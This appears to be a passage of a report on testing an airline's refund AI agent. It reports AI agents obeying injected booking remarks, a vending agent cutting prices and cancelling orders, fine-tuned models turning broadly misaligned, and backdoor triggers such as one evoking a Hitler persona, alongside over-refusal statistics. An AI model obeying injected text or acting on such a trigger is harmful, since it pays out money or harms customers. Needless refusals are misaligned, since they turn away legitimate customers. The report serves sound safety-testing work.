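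In long conversations, the software may compress older turns into a summary to save space. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that models failed in different ways before and after this compression. Two small models got much worse as the conversation grew and partly recovered after compression, while a larger one continued to decline. Testers would have to treat the compressed and uncompressed conversations as different states, even if the customer's facts were identical.

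The airline can check its summary by writing pairs of conversations that reach the same state by different routes, then giving the agent the same next message in both. If the results differ more often than when testers repeat one conversation unchanged, the summary is missing something that affects the results. A refund tool with the policy built in will always pass this check for rules that use only database fields. The agent's statements about the policy depend on the transcript, so the airline needs to test those with whole conversations.

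## Hostile inputs and the limits of sampling

Operational testing treats customers' messages as random draws, and the zero-failure bound depends on that assumption. A customer who wants the agent to fail breaks it by choosing each message after seeing the agent's last answer.

### Average case and worst case

Let D(x) be the probability that a customer sends the text x, and p(x) the probability that the agent fails when it receives x. The failure rate is an average over real use:

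Σ D(x) × p(x)

An attacker looks for the largest value of p(x) among all the texts they could write, which can be far higher than the average failure rate across ordinary conversations. Suppose some 40-word message makes the agent pay a forbidden refund half the time, and honest customers would type it by accident less than once in 10^30 conversations. The message adds nothing measurable to the failure rate, and no feasible sample would include it, but an attacker who finds it gets a refund on about half of their attempts. A clean run of 3,000 random conversations is therefore compatible with any worst case, including a message that always works.

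Including attackers in the airline's operational profile doesn't reliably predict the failure rate, because attackers change their messages when the system changes. If one conversation in 500 is hostile, a sample of 3,000 contains about six, and those six show how people attacked whatever system the airline used before. If somebody posts a successful attack message on a forum and 2,000 people copy it, the failure rate jumps even though the agent hasn't changed.

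Even an attacker who learns nothing between attempts can succeed by persistence. If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after about 693 attempts and a 95% chance after about 3,000. The zero-failure bound comes from the same calculation, so about 3,000 clean conversations support a limit of one in 1,000 on the failure rate.

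Real attempts do not all have the same chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan, whose strongest attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Some targets are easy to break and others very hard, so simply repeating attempts succeeds less often than the formula predicts. Attackers can improve their odds by learning from each failure.

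### Hostile customers and hostile documents

In indirect prompt injection, a third party rather than the customer hides instructions in material that the model reads while doing its job. Suppose a fraudster places a remark on a booking containing instructions for the refund agent. When an honest customer asks about her flight, the agent looks up the booking and reads the remark along with the fare and date. If the agent obeys, it may issue a refund that nobody in the conversation requested.

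*AutoPI* (2026) defines prompt injection by dividing the input into a system prompt, a user message and data such as retrieved documents and tool results. The model should follow instructions in the system prompt and the user message, but not instructions in the data. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, traces the weakness to an old problem in computer security. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that agents generally combine trusted instructions and untrusted data into one input without clearly separating them.

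A model can be good at resisting one kind of attacker and poor at resisting another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat its predecessor on every prompt injection test, but that it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested in agent settings without production safeguards. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks by the user succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while instructions hidden in material the agent processes succeeded 3.77% of the time. The 0.05% figure probably understates the risk, because the attacker was GPT-Red, an OpenAI model whose attacks OpenAI also uses to train its products.

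### Fixed test sets and adaptive attackers

A static test runs a fixed list of attacks. In an adaptive test, as *LLMail-Inject* (2025) defines it, attackers see whether each attempt succeeded and refine the next one. A static test samples from what *AutoPI* calls a "frozen distribution", so against an attacker it has the same weakness as a sample of ordinary conversations.

CAISI compared new attacks with known ones on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an October 2024 model that resisted known attacks well. Its staff and the UK AI Security Institute developed the new attacks on a random subset of office tasks, then tried them on held-out tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in three other environments, which suggests that an attacker can prepare without knowing the target in detail.

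Defenses added to a model show similar gaps. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defenses on five models and found that static benchmarks often overestimate their effectiveness. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, on a small model, defenses that let through few static attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. That comparison exaggerates the gap, since the static rate comes from 420 cases and the adaptive rate from 40 chosen because they were vulnerable. Adaptive testing can also miss weaknesses. *AutoDojo* cites a study of image classifiers that broke 13 defenses whose developers had already tested them adaptively.

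Newer models resist attacks much better, but attackers have improved too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that a stronger automated attacker could still reliably mislead models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), the automated attacker GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 on 84% of scenarios outside its training set, while human attackers had succeeded on only a small share. It also got a live AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, a system similar to the refund agent, to cut one price to $0.50, list an expensive item at the same price and cancel another customer's order.

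Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results from both kinds of test. On a fixed set of 1,130 attacks, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of success with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. The table gives the results against attackers who refine their attempts, for the model with extended thinking and no added safeguards. The last column is our calculation of how many scenarios would have failed if every attempt had the same chance of success.

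| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once | Expected if all attempts were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Operating a desktop | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 |

Successful attacks cluster in a few scenarios. On the desktop, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where about one attempt in 13 worked. The 0.54% average describes neither that scenario nor the other 13, and a tester who reports only the average hides the scenario that an attacker would return to.

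These tests do not predict real attacks. Anthropic calls its attacker deliberately permissive, because real attackers rarely know the target so well and risk detection when they try repeatedly. But the attacker in the coding test had practiced on earlier models, so it may have missed weaknesses specific to Opus 5.

Results also vary with the setting and the length of the attack. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment, while on a graphical desktop without safeguards the attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% within 200. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with single messages and with whole conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single messages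 to 73% in conversation. The rate against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell to about 8%, the lowest of any model in conversation. An airline that chose its model by single-message scores could therefore choose one that is easier to attack in conversation.

### Hostile road users and locked systems

Automated vehicles also meet hostile people, such as the protesters who immobilized robotaxis in San Francisco in 2023. But someone who wants to interfere with a car on the road has to be there, can affect only a few cars at a time, risks injury or arrest, and usually gains nothing. Such acts are probably rare and steady enough for a fleet's mileage to include them at a representative rate. Someone attacking the refund agent can work from anywhere, automate the attempts, reuse a message that works, and collect up to $500 each time. The car industry handles attacks on a vehicle's software under a separate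 cybersecurity standard, not by counting miles.

Security engineers test constantly, but they do not claim that testing covers all of an attacker's options. If a team hired to break into a system fails, its client learns that this team did not find a way in within the time it had. Stronger guarantees come from how a system is built. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so an attacker making a billion guesses a second for a century has about one chance in 10^20 of finding it. This estimate follows from how the key was generated, not from trying keys, and it holds only if no method is faster than guessing. No comparable calculation gives the number of messages that would make a language model issue a forbidden refund.

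### Limits on attempts, tools and budgets

The airline can limit attempts per account. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker with five attempts succeeds with a probability of about 0.5%. An attacker with 200 accounts gets 1,000 attempts and a 63% chance, so the limit depends on how well the airline checks who opens accounts. Attackers can also practice on other models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports a contest where more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 models and broke every model at least once. Some attacks worked across models, and those that beat a robust model were especially likely to work on weaker ones. A per-customer limit doesn't stop an attack placed in a booking remark, because each honest customer who asks about that booking triggers another attempt.

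Limiting the tools is more effective, because it limits the harm whatever the model does. The $500 ceiling does this only partly, since 1,000 successful attacks could still cost up to $500,000. A refund tool that enforces the booking rules stops hostile customers as well as honest mistakes, and if the lookup tool opens only the logged-in customer's bookings, the agent cannot fetch a stranger's. Information flow control extends this by tracking which data came from untrusted sources and blocking actions that depend on it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES, a system of this kind that Microsoft designed to prevent indirect injection by fixed rules.

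This leaves the cases where the job depends on untrusted text. A customer who claims a refund because of illness may attach a doctor's letter, and the agent has to act on the letter's contents. Many of the defenses in *AutoDojo* either made the agent much less useful or were insecure.

Testers can estimate the attacker's success rate as well. They fix an attacker, a number of attempts and a set of scenarios, and count the scenarios in which the attacker succeeds. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) recommends fixing and reporting the number of attempts in advance, since the success rate depends on it. The zero-failure bound then applies, with scenarios in place of conversations. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 browsing scenarios. If those were a random sample, the attacker would succeed in at most about 2.3% of such scenarios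 within ten attempts, at 95% confidence.

That limit applies to only one attacker. Kurakin and colleagues found that every model they tested became less resistant as the attacker became more capable, so a better attacker would make the figure out of date even if the agent stayed the same. An attack may also fail because the attacker is weak. *RAISED* (2026) reports an adaptive attack on its own defense in which the search never received a signal it could learn from, and does not count the attack's failure as evidence of robustness. A large number of successful attacks can mislead too, because they may be one attack repeated many times, as Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. Statistical forecasts that extrapolate from small tests to large numbers of queries don't solve these problems, because they assume that queries do not adapt to the agent's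 replies.

### What robustness certificates guarantee

A robustness certificate is a proof that a system's output stays the same for every input in a specified set around a given input. For an image classifier, the set might be all images whose pixels differ from the original by less than some amount. For text, researchers usually define the set by edits, such as replacing up to a certain number of words.

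One method works by voting. Suppose the airline wants a filter that labels a 40-word booking remark harmless or hostile. The filter shows a classifier four randomly chosen words, hides the other 36, repeats this many times and takes the majority label. An attacker who replaces d words can affect only the selections that include at least one of them, which make up a share of

Δ = 1 − C(40 − d, 4) / C(40, 4)

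where C(n, k) counts combinations, as before. The attacker can therefore move at most a share Δ of the votes, and the label cannot change if the majority is larger than ½ + Δ. For two replaced words, Δ is 19%, so a majority above 69% is enough. For six, Δ is 49%, and the vote has to be almost unanimous. For seven, Δ exceeds 50%, and no majority is enough. In practice the filter estimates the majority from a finite number of selections, so the proof holds at a stated confidence level.

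Giving the classifier only four words out of 40 reduces its accuracy, because four words often reveal little about a remark. But if it were given 20 words, one replaced word could affect half the selections, and the filter could not certify anything.

Another method, erase-and-check, protects a filter against added text. The filter checks the message and every version with up to d words removed from the end, and blocks the message if it flags any of them. If it flags a hostile request, it will therefore also block that request with up to d words added to the end, because one of the versions it checks is the original request. With d = 20, this takes 21 checks per message. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages independently of the others, the filter would block about 19% of them.

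Both proofs show that a label will not change, but not that it is right. For the refund decision, an unchanging label can be harmful. The two earlier requests, one for the return flight only and one for the outbound flight only, differ by a single word but need opposite answers. A certificate covering every one-word change would prove that the agent gives both requests the same answer, so one of its answers must be wrong.

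These certificates also cover only a single decision by a filter, not a ten-turn conversation with tool calls. They apply only to messages within a set distance of a known one, whereas a hostile customer can write a completely new message.

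## Failures that come from knowledge outside the task

The refund agent runs on a general-purpose model that learned law, medicine, programming and the refund rules of many airlines before this airline wrote its system prompt. The prompt directs the model's behavior but removes none of that knowledge, so the agent can fail on subjects unrelated to refunds, for example by giving a customer wrong advice about a divorce. A lane-keeping system that leaves its operational design domain (ODD) may steer badly, but it cannot give legal advice because it has learned nothing about law.

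Khlaaf's proposal to assess each intended use separately assumes that a narrow use is easier to assess than a general model. The airline does have less to test, since it doesn't need to measure how well the agent performs unrelated tasks. But the agent may not have fewer ways to fail. It might answer requests unrelated to refunds, or apply general knowledge where the airline's policy differs. Customers might use skills that no tester thought to try, and training the model received for another purpose might change how it behaves in this job.

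### Requests that have nothing to do with the job

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, mention shopping bots that give coding advice. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how well models keep to an assigned job. They wrote system prompts for 21 agents, including a bank helper, a medical scheduler and a human-resources assistant. Each prompt listed what the agent should handle and what it must refuse, and supplied a standard reply for anything out of scope. In English, each agent received three sets of questions:

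- 50 legitimate questions, which three people had checked against the agent's rules
- 3,351 factual exam questions on unrelated subjects
- the same 3,351 questions after a language model had rewritten them to look like the agent's own business, while still asking for the same answer

They tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and six closed ones. The table gives the English results for nine of them.

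| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.0% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.0% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
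| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-3 (1.7B) | 81.6% | 18.5% | 1.0% |

A tester who tried only the plain questions would have rated Qwen-3 (235B) and Gemini 2.5 Pro about equal, but they scored 70 points apart on the disguised ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku did better on the disguised questions than on the plain ones, so testers can't assume that one set is a harder version of the other.

Lei and colleagues combine the three figures into one score, the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average refusal rate. Mistral (24B) scored 80%, higher than the much larger Qwen-3, even though it refused 27% of legitimate questions. An airline could hardly use an agent that refused so many, so it should look at the figures separately.

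Answering one off-topic question also made a model more likely to answer another. Lei and colleagues took disguised questions that a model had answered and followed each with another off-topic question. With Llama-3.3 as the human-resources assistant, refusals fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised ones. An agent's first-turn refusal rate therefore poorly predicts its refusal rate later in the conversation.

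The set-up differs from ordinary customer service because few airline customers send exam questions, and fewer disguise them. A correct answer about chemistry also does the airline little harm. Lei and colleagues argue that an agent that answers a forbidden but harmless question can't be trusted with more complex rules. This is plausible, but a model might answer a chemistry question and still refuse a forbidden refund. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to an agent launched now.

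### Where general knowledge and the policy disagree

The airline's policy lets customers cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking. US federal rules give a similar right, but only for bookings made at least a week before departure. The model probably saw the federal rule often in training, but it sees the airline's clause only when the policy search returns it. If the model follows the federal rule, the agent will refuse to cancel a booking made this morning for a flight tomorrow and tell the customer that she needed to book a week ahead. That is a false statement of the policy, which is one of the airline's three failures.

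The best-known case about a chatbot's false policy statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where Air Canada ruled out applications after travel.

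Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused the partial refund. It argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal disagreed and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

The decision shows that a single false statement can make a company liable, but it is weak evidence that general knowledge overrode the policy. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the reply may have come from a script that nobody had updated.

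Testers can check for this failure by changing the clause in a test copy of the policy from 24 hours to 30, then asking about a booking made 27 hours ago. An agent that works from the supplied policy will grant the refund, and one that relies on general knowledge will refuse it.

### Skills that nobody tested

The model behind the refund agent can probably converse in dozens of languages, whether or not the airline intended it to. Lei and colleagues repeated their tests in Chinese and Hindi. Gemma-3 (27B) refused 94% of plain off-topic questions in English but only about half in Chinese. Qwen-3 (235B) refused 29% of disguised questions in English and 62% in Hindi. The English results therefore did not predict whether refusals would rise or fall in another language.

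If a customer asks the refund agent to explain the policy in Tagalog, the agent may mistranslate a clause, and the airline's staff may be unable to check the translation. Languages are easy to list, and software can detect them and pass requests in unsupported ones to a person. Other skills are harder to anticipate because nobody has a complete list of what a general-purpose model can do. The same model can write a legal threat, decode a scrambled message or play a character.

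### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a smaller set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues found that this can affect the model's behavior far outside the subject of the examples, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests that the assistant answered with insecure code, without warning the user. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves.

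*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a rate of 20% of answers on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions the researchers fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

Domingues and colleagues measured the effect in eight open-weight models, each fine-tuned on 13 sets of examples. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training. For 12 of the sets, they also trained comparison models on the same requests with good answers, and these models barely changed. The score is the increase in bad behavior after fine-tuning, divided by the largest increase possible. A behavior that rises from 20% of answers to 40% scores 0.25, because it rose 20 points out of a possible 80.

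Averaged over eight behaviors and all 13 sets, the score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with Gemma-4-31B at 0.079. Qwen and Gemma are the newest models, but their low averages may not mean that the problem is fading. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method left much of Qwen's unusual architecture untouched, and Gemma still scored 0.425 on deception.

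The same study shows that a small test can miss misalignment. Averaged over the eight models, those fine-tuned on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions but scored 0.18 on discrimination. Those trained on bad mathematics answers also appeared aligned on the eight questions but scored 0.31 on deception. These figures come from one training run per combination, scored by model judges, so the small differences between models may not be reliable.

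### Misbehavior that appears only in certain contexts

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuned models that pass the standard misalignment questions. In one experiment they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to those questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

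In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Its rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. When a system prompt asked for the answer as Python text, the rate was 25%. Companies often ask an agent for output in a fixed format so that other software can read it, and an engineer who added such an instruction after testing could set off behavior that the tests never showed.

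GPT-4.1 models trained on the security-course examples, which had looked harmless in the original work, also gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question had a similar classroom framing, and almost never otherwise. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect (0.3%).

Someone can also plant a trigger on purpose. Dubiński and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Betley's group trained a model on 90 questions whose answers fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions carried the same unusual formatting instruction. The model normally behaved like ChatGPT, but when the prompt included that instruction, it often took on the Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. When asked its name in that format, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time.

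Like a rare attack message, a planted trigger would almost never appear in a sample of real conversations, but whoever planted it could use it at will.

Dubiński and colleagues then tried to prevent the effect by adding a system prompt about roleplay during training. This mostly worked when they left the prompt out during testing, but when they included it, the model claimed to be Hitler almost every time. With a related prompt, "When roleplaying, be funny!", models from some training runs never made the claim, while models from others made it in 90% of their answers. Two developers who followed the same training procedure could therefore end up with models that behave very differently.

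Training on harmless examples can also lead a model to give bad answers in other contexts. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on 1,000 examples in which sharing or keeping data was right, such as preserving research data so that others could check it. They then asked the models about privacy-sensitive cases, such as handling data about a mobile app's users. The rate of bad answers rose from 0.2–2.4% before training to 12–31% after it, while the rate on the eight standard questions stayed at 2% or below.

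If the airline fine-tuned its model on transcripts from an internal help desk, where staff have good reason to share passenger records, the refund agent might share those records more readily with customers. A general safety test might not reveal this.

These set-ups are artificial. Dubiński and colleagues call their own small-scale and filled much of their training data with bad examples. Bakman and colleagues had a language model write test questions that resembled the training questions, and rewording them reduced the effect without removing it. All these studies evaluated the models' written answers, so they don't show how often a fine-tuned agent with tools would take a harmful action. An airline that never fine-tunes its model avoids the most direct version of the problem but still depends on how the developer trained the model.

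Still, the experiments show that a model can behave well on one set of prompts and badly on others that seem no more dangerous.

### What outside knowledge is worth

Most of what the model learned outside the task helps it. The refund agent needs general knowledge to see that "I can't face the trip after what happened to Mum" may be a bereavement claim, to read a doctor's letter, or to understand a customer who spells badly. The failures described above may also be rare in ordinary use. A customer who persuades the agent to write a poem costs the airline a fraction of a cent, and the agent's tools limit the damage it can do.

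The airline can also restrict the agent. Yunis and colleagues compared several ways to do this on Mistral-7B, a small model. They allowed six kinds of language task, such as summarizing and judging sentiment, and taught the model to refuse mathematics and programming tasks. They then tested it on kinds of off-task requests that were not in the training.

| Method | Allowed requests wrongly refused | Trained kinds of off-task request refused | New kinds of off-task request refused |
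|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning on examples of answers and refusals | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse replies | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers (training that disrupts the model's internal processing of off-task requests) | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe (a separate classifier that reads the model's internal state) | 19% | 100% | 91% |

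Every trained method looks excellent in the middle column, which shows what a tester would naturally measure. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than a plain system prompt on new kinds of request, though it did much better in other experiments, where the examples of requests to refuse were more varied. Results also depended on the task. When the researchers allowed mathematics and programming instead, the probe wrongly refused 4% of allowed requests and still caught 93% of new off-task ones. Results varied widely between kinds of request in both cases, and the models are two years old.

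A simpler method, from Lei and colleagues, adds a sentence after each user message telling the model to return to its system prompt before answering. With Llama-3.3 (70B), refusals of disguised questions rose from 4% to 85%, while acceptance of legitimate questions fell only from 99.6% to 98.3%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, refusals rose from 37% to 94%, but acceptance fell from 97% to 57%. With Mistral (24B) in Hindi, acceptance fell from 67% to 19%.

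Small increases in wrongful refusals matter because legitimate customers far outnumber people asking off-topic questions. With GPT-5, the added sentence raised refusals of plain off-topic questions from 98.4% to 99.3%, and wrongful refusals from 10 to 19 out of 1,050. Suppose 2% of the refund agent's million monthly conversations are plain off-topic questions. At those rates, the airline would stop about 190 more off-topic answers a month but turn away about 8,400 more legitimate customers. Nine extra refusals are too few for a precise estimate, but the added sentence seems to do more harm than good unless disguised requests are common or harmful.

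Choosing a smaller model does not solve the problem either. Smaller models have presumably learned less, but in *OffTopicEval* they were generally worse at refusing off-topic questions. Qwen-3 (1.7B) answered most of the plain ones, and GPT-4o mini refused those reliably but also refused a third of legitimate questions.

Repairs to a badly fine-tuned model help but have limits. When Dubiński and colleagues trained their insecure-code model further on 10,000 ordinary helpful answers, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.41% with the Python prompt and about 0.1% without it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%, and that adjusting the model's internal signals as it wrote lowered the rate only to between 21% and 24%.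 Bakman and colleagues largely removed the privacy problem with good examples from the affected domain, but general safety examples did not reliably help. A developer can use that remedy only after working out which domain the training has affected.

### Which of these failures a tester could list in advance

Conflicts between general knowledge and the policy are the easiest to list, because the policy has a finite number of clauses. The airline can compare each clause with common practice and write tests wherever they differ.

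Testers have no complete list of off-topic requests, but nearly all such requests call for the same response, so testers can sample widely from other subjects. They should include disguised requests and try them both at the start of a conversation and late in it. They should run at least as many legitimate questions, because an agent that refuses every request would pass every off-topic test.

For unlisted skills, the tester can cover languages, file types and other things that software can detect. Beyond that, limiting what the agent's tools can do is more practical than guessing what the model can do.

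Effects of earlier training are the hardest to anticipate. The triggers that Dubiński and colleagues found mostly resembled the training data, so a developer who still has that data could write test prompts that imitate it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning helps to predict how badly it will answer afterwards. This could help a developer rank questions it already has, but not think of new ones.

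An airline that rents a model through an online service usually does not have access to the training data or the model's internals. For the airline, these effects, especially planted triggers, belong with the unknown hazards that SOTIF treats separately. The airline can ask the developer what data the model was trained on, and it can limit what the agent can do if the answer is incomplete.

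## Whether test inputs resemble real use

The zero-failure bound requires the airline to test the refund agent on conversations drawn from its operational profile, but there are no such conversations before launch. Developers of automated vehicles are better placed because they can record human drivers before any automated car is on the road. Norden and colleagues learned their model of ordinary traffic from such recordings.

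The airline therefore has to test on a substitute. Let Q(x) be the probability that the substitute produces the input x, with D(x) and p(x) as before. Suppose the substitute never produces a share u of real conversations, and that every other input is at most c times as likely in real use as in the tests. Then

Σ D(x) × p(x) ≤ c × Σ Q(x) × p(x) + u

The limit includes u because the agent might fail in every conversation that the tests leave out. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the sum on the right is at most about one in 1,000. If c is 3 and u is 1%, the limit on the real failure rate is 1.3%, or 13,000 failures a month instead of 1,000. More tests shrink only the first term, so if u is 1%, no number of tests can bring the limit below 10,000 failures a month. The airline can estimate c for things it can count, such as fare types, but it can only guess at u.

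### Staff transcripts and shadow running

If the airline's staff already handle refunds by chat, their transcripts are the closest thing to records of real use. Testers pick a customer message at random, restore the booking record as it stood that day, give the agent the conversation up to and including that message, and check its next reply.

These transcripts can mislead because people probably write differently to a person than to a machine, and the staff may have seen only the cases that the website's refund form could not handle. The staff's decisions are also an imperfect guide to the correct answer, since an employee may have made an exception for a grieving customer that the written policy does not allow.

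In shadow running, the agent receives live messages and drafts replies, but customers see only what the staff write. The inputs reflect this week's delays and policy. The booking lookup can run normally because it changes nothing, but the software only records the agent's refund requests and does not pay them. Reviewers can start with the cases where the agent and the employee decided differently, though they will then miss cases where both made the same mistake.

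Transcripts and shadow running both test the agent one step at a time. The customer's second message responds to the employee's first reply, not the agent's, so neither method could produce a conversation in which a customer quotes the agent's own mistake back to it, however many months it covered.

### Simulated customers

Benchmarks such as τ-bench usually replace real customers with a language model, which can hold a whole conversation with the agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by comparing 31 of these simulators with 451 people who played the customers in τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks. The people and the simulators faced the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2.

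The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models used to simulate customers gave inflated success rates. In the most extreme case, the failure rate was about two-fifths lower with simulated customers than with people.

Simulated customers were easier to serve. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Simulated customers tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers up front, where a person might write only that they need help with a return. When something went wrong, they often tried another approach, while people complained ("This is ridiculous... why can't you just waive the fees"). That kind of pressure might push the refund agent into making a forbidden payment, so the simulated test is weakest on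 the failure the airline most needs to catch.

Rewriting the simulator's instructions did not fix this. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human-like, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its success rates were further from people's.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the result also depends on which model plays the customer. The same GPT-4o agent had a success rate of 67.0% on τ-bench's retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

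They also chose 18 tasks, spread evenly from those where the agent always failed with a simulated customer to those where it always succeeded, and gave them to people. The agent's average success rate was similar with simulated customers (50%) and with participants in the United States (45.2%), but the results differed more within groups of tasks. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. Part of this difference is probably chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five runs each, and a task that succeeds 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five. Still, the airline could not use a close match between the averages to identify which refund requests its agent gets wrong.

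The simulated results were off by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of the first group and 39.4% of the second.

Participants in both studies were playing a role, so none stood to lose money. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in each conversation, a model read the real exchange so far and wrote the customer's next message. A second model classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

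The simulator did well with people who went on to buy. Among those who did not, 13.5% of simulated messages showed resistance, compared with 25.1% of real ones, and 40.1% weighed up the offer, compared with 21.9%. Telling the simulator it could lose interest made its average more accurate but barely narrowed the difference in error between buyers and non-buyers. This evidence comes from a single-author preprint about one sales service, and someone who wants a refund has more reason to persist than someone being sold a subscription. But a real customer whom the refund agent wrongly turns away may leave, while a simulated customer that keeps asking gives the agent a second chance to correct its mistake.

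A failure with a simulated customer is still worth fixing, but the rate of such failures doesn't transfer to real customers. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from each domain.

### Small beta tests

A beta test gives the agent to a small share of customers before the full launch. If the website randomly routes 1% of refund chats to it, the airline gets 10,000 conversations a month that come from the operational profile, in which customers respond to the agent's actual replies. A month without a failure supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about three in 10,000, equivalent to 300 failures a month at full scale.

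It is hard to choose beta testers who resemble real users. Volunteers are likely to be more patient and more comfortable with chatbots than a traveler stranded at midnight, and employees already know the policy. Timing also matters, because a beta test run in a quiet February will miss the requests that summer storms cause.

A beta also may not count as testing before launch, because the customers, refunds and disclosures are all real. The airline can have staff approve each refund before it is paid, but it is then testing the agent and the staff together.

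### Replaying real conversations through a new model

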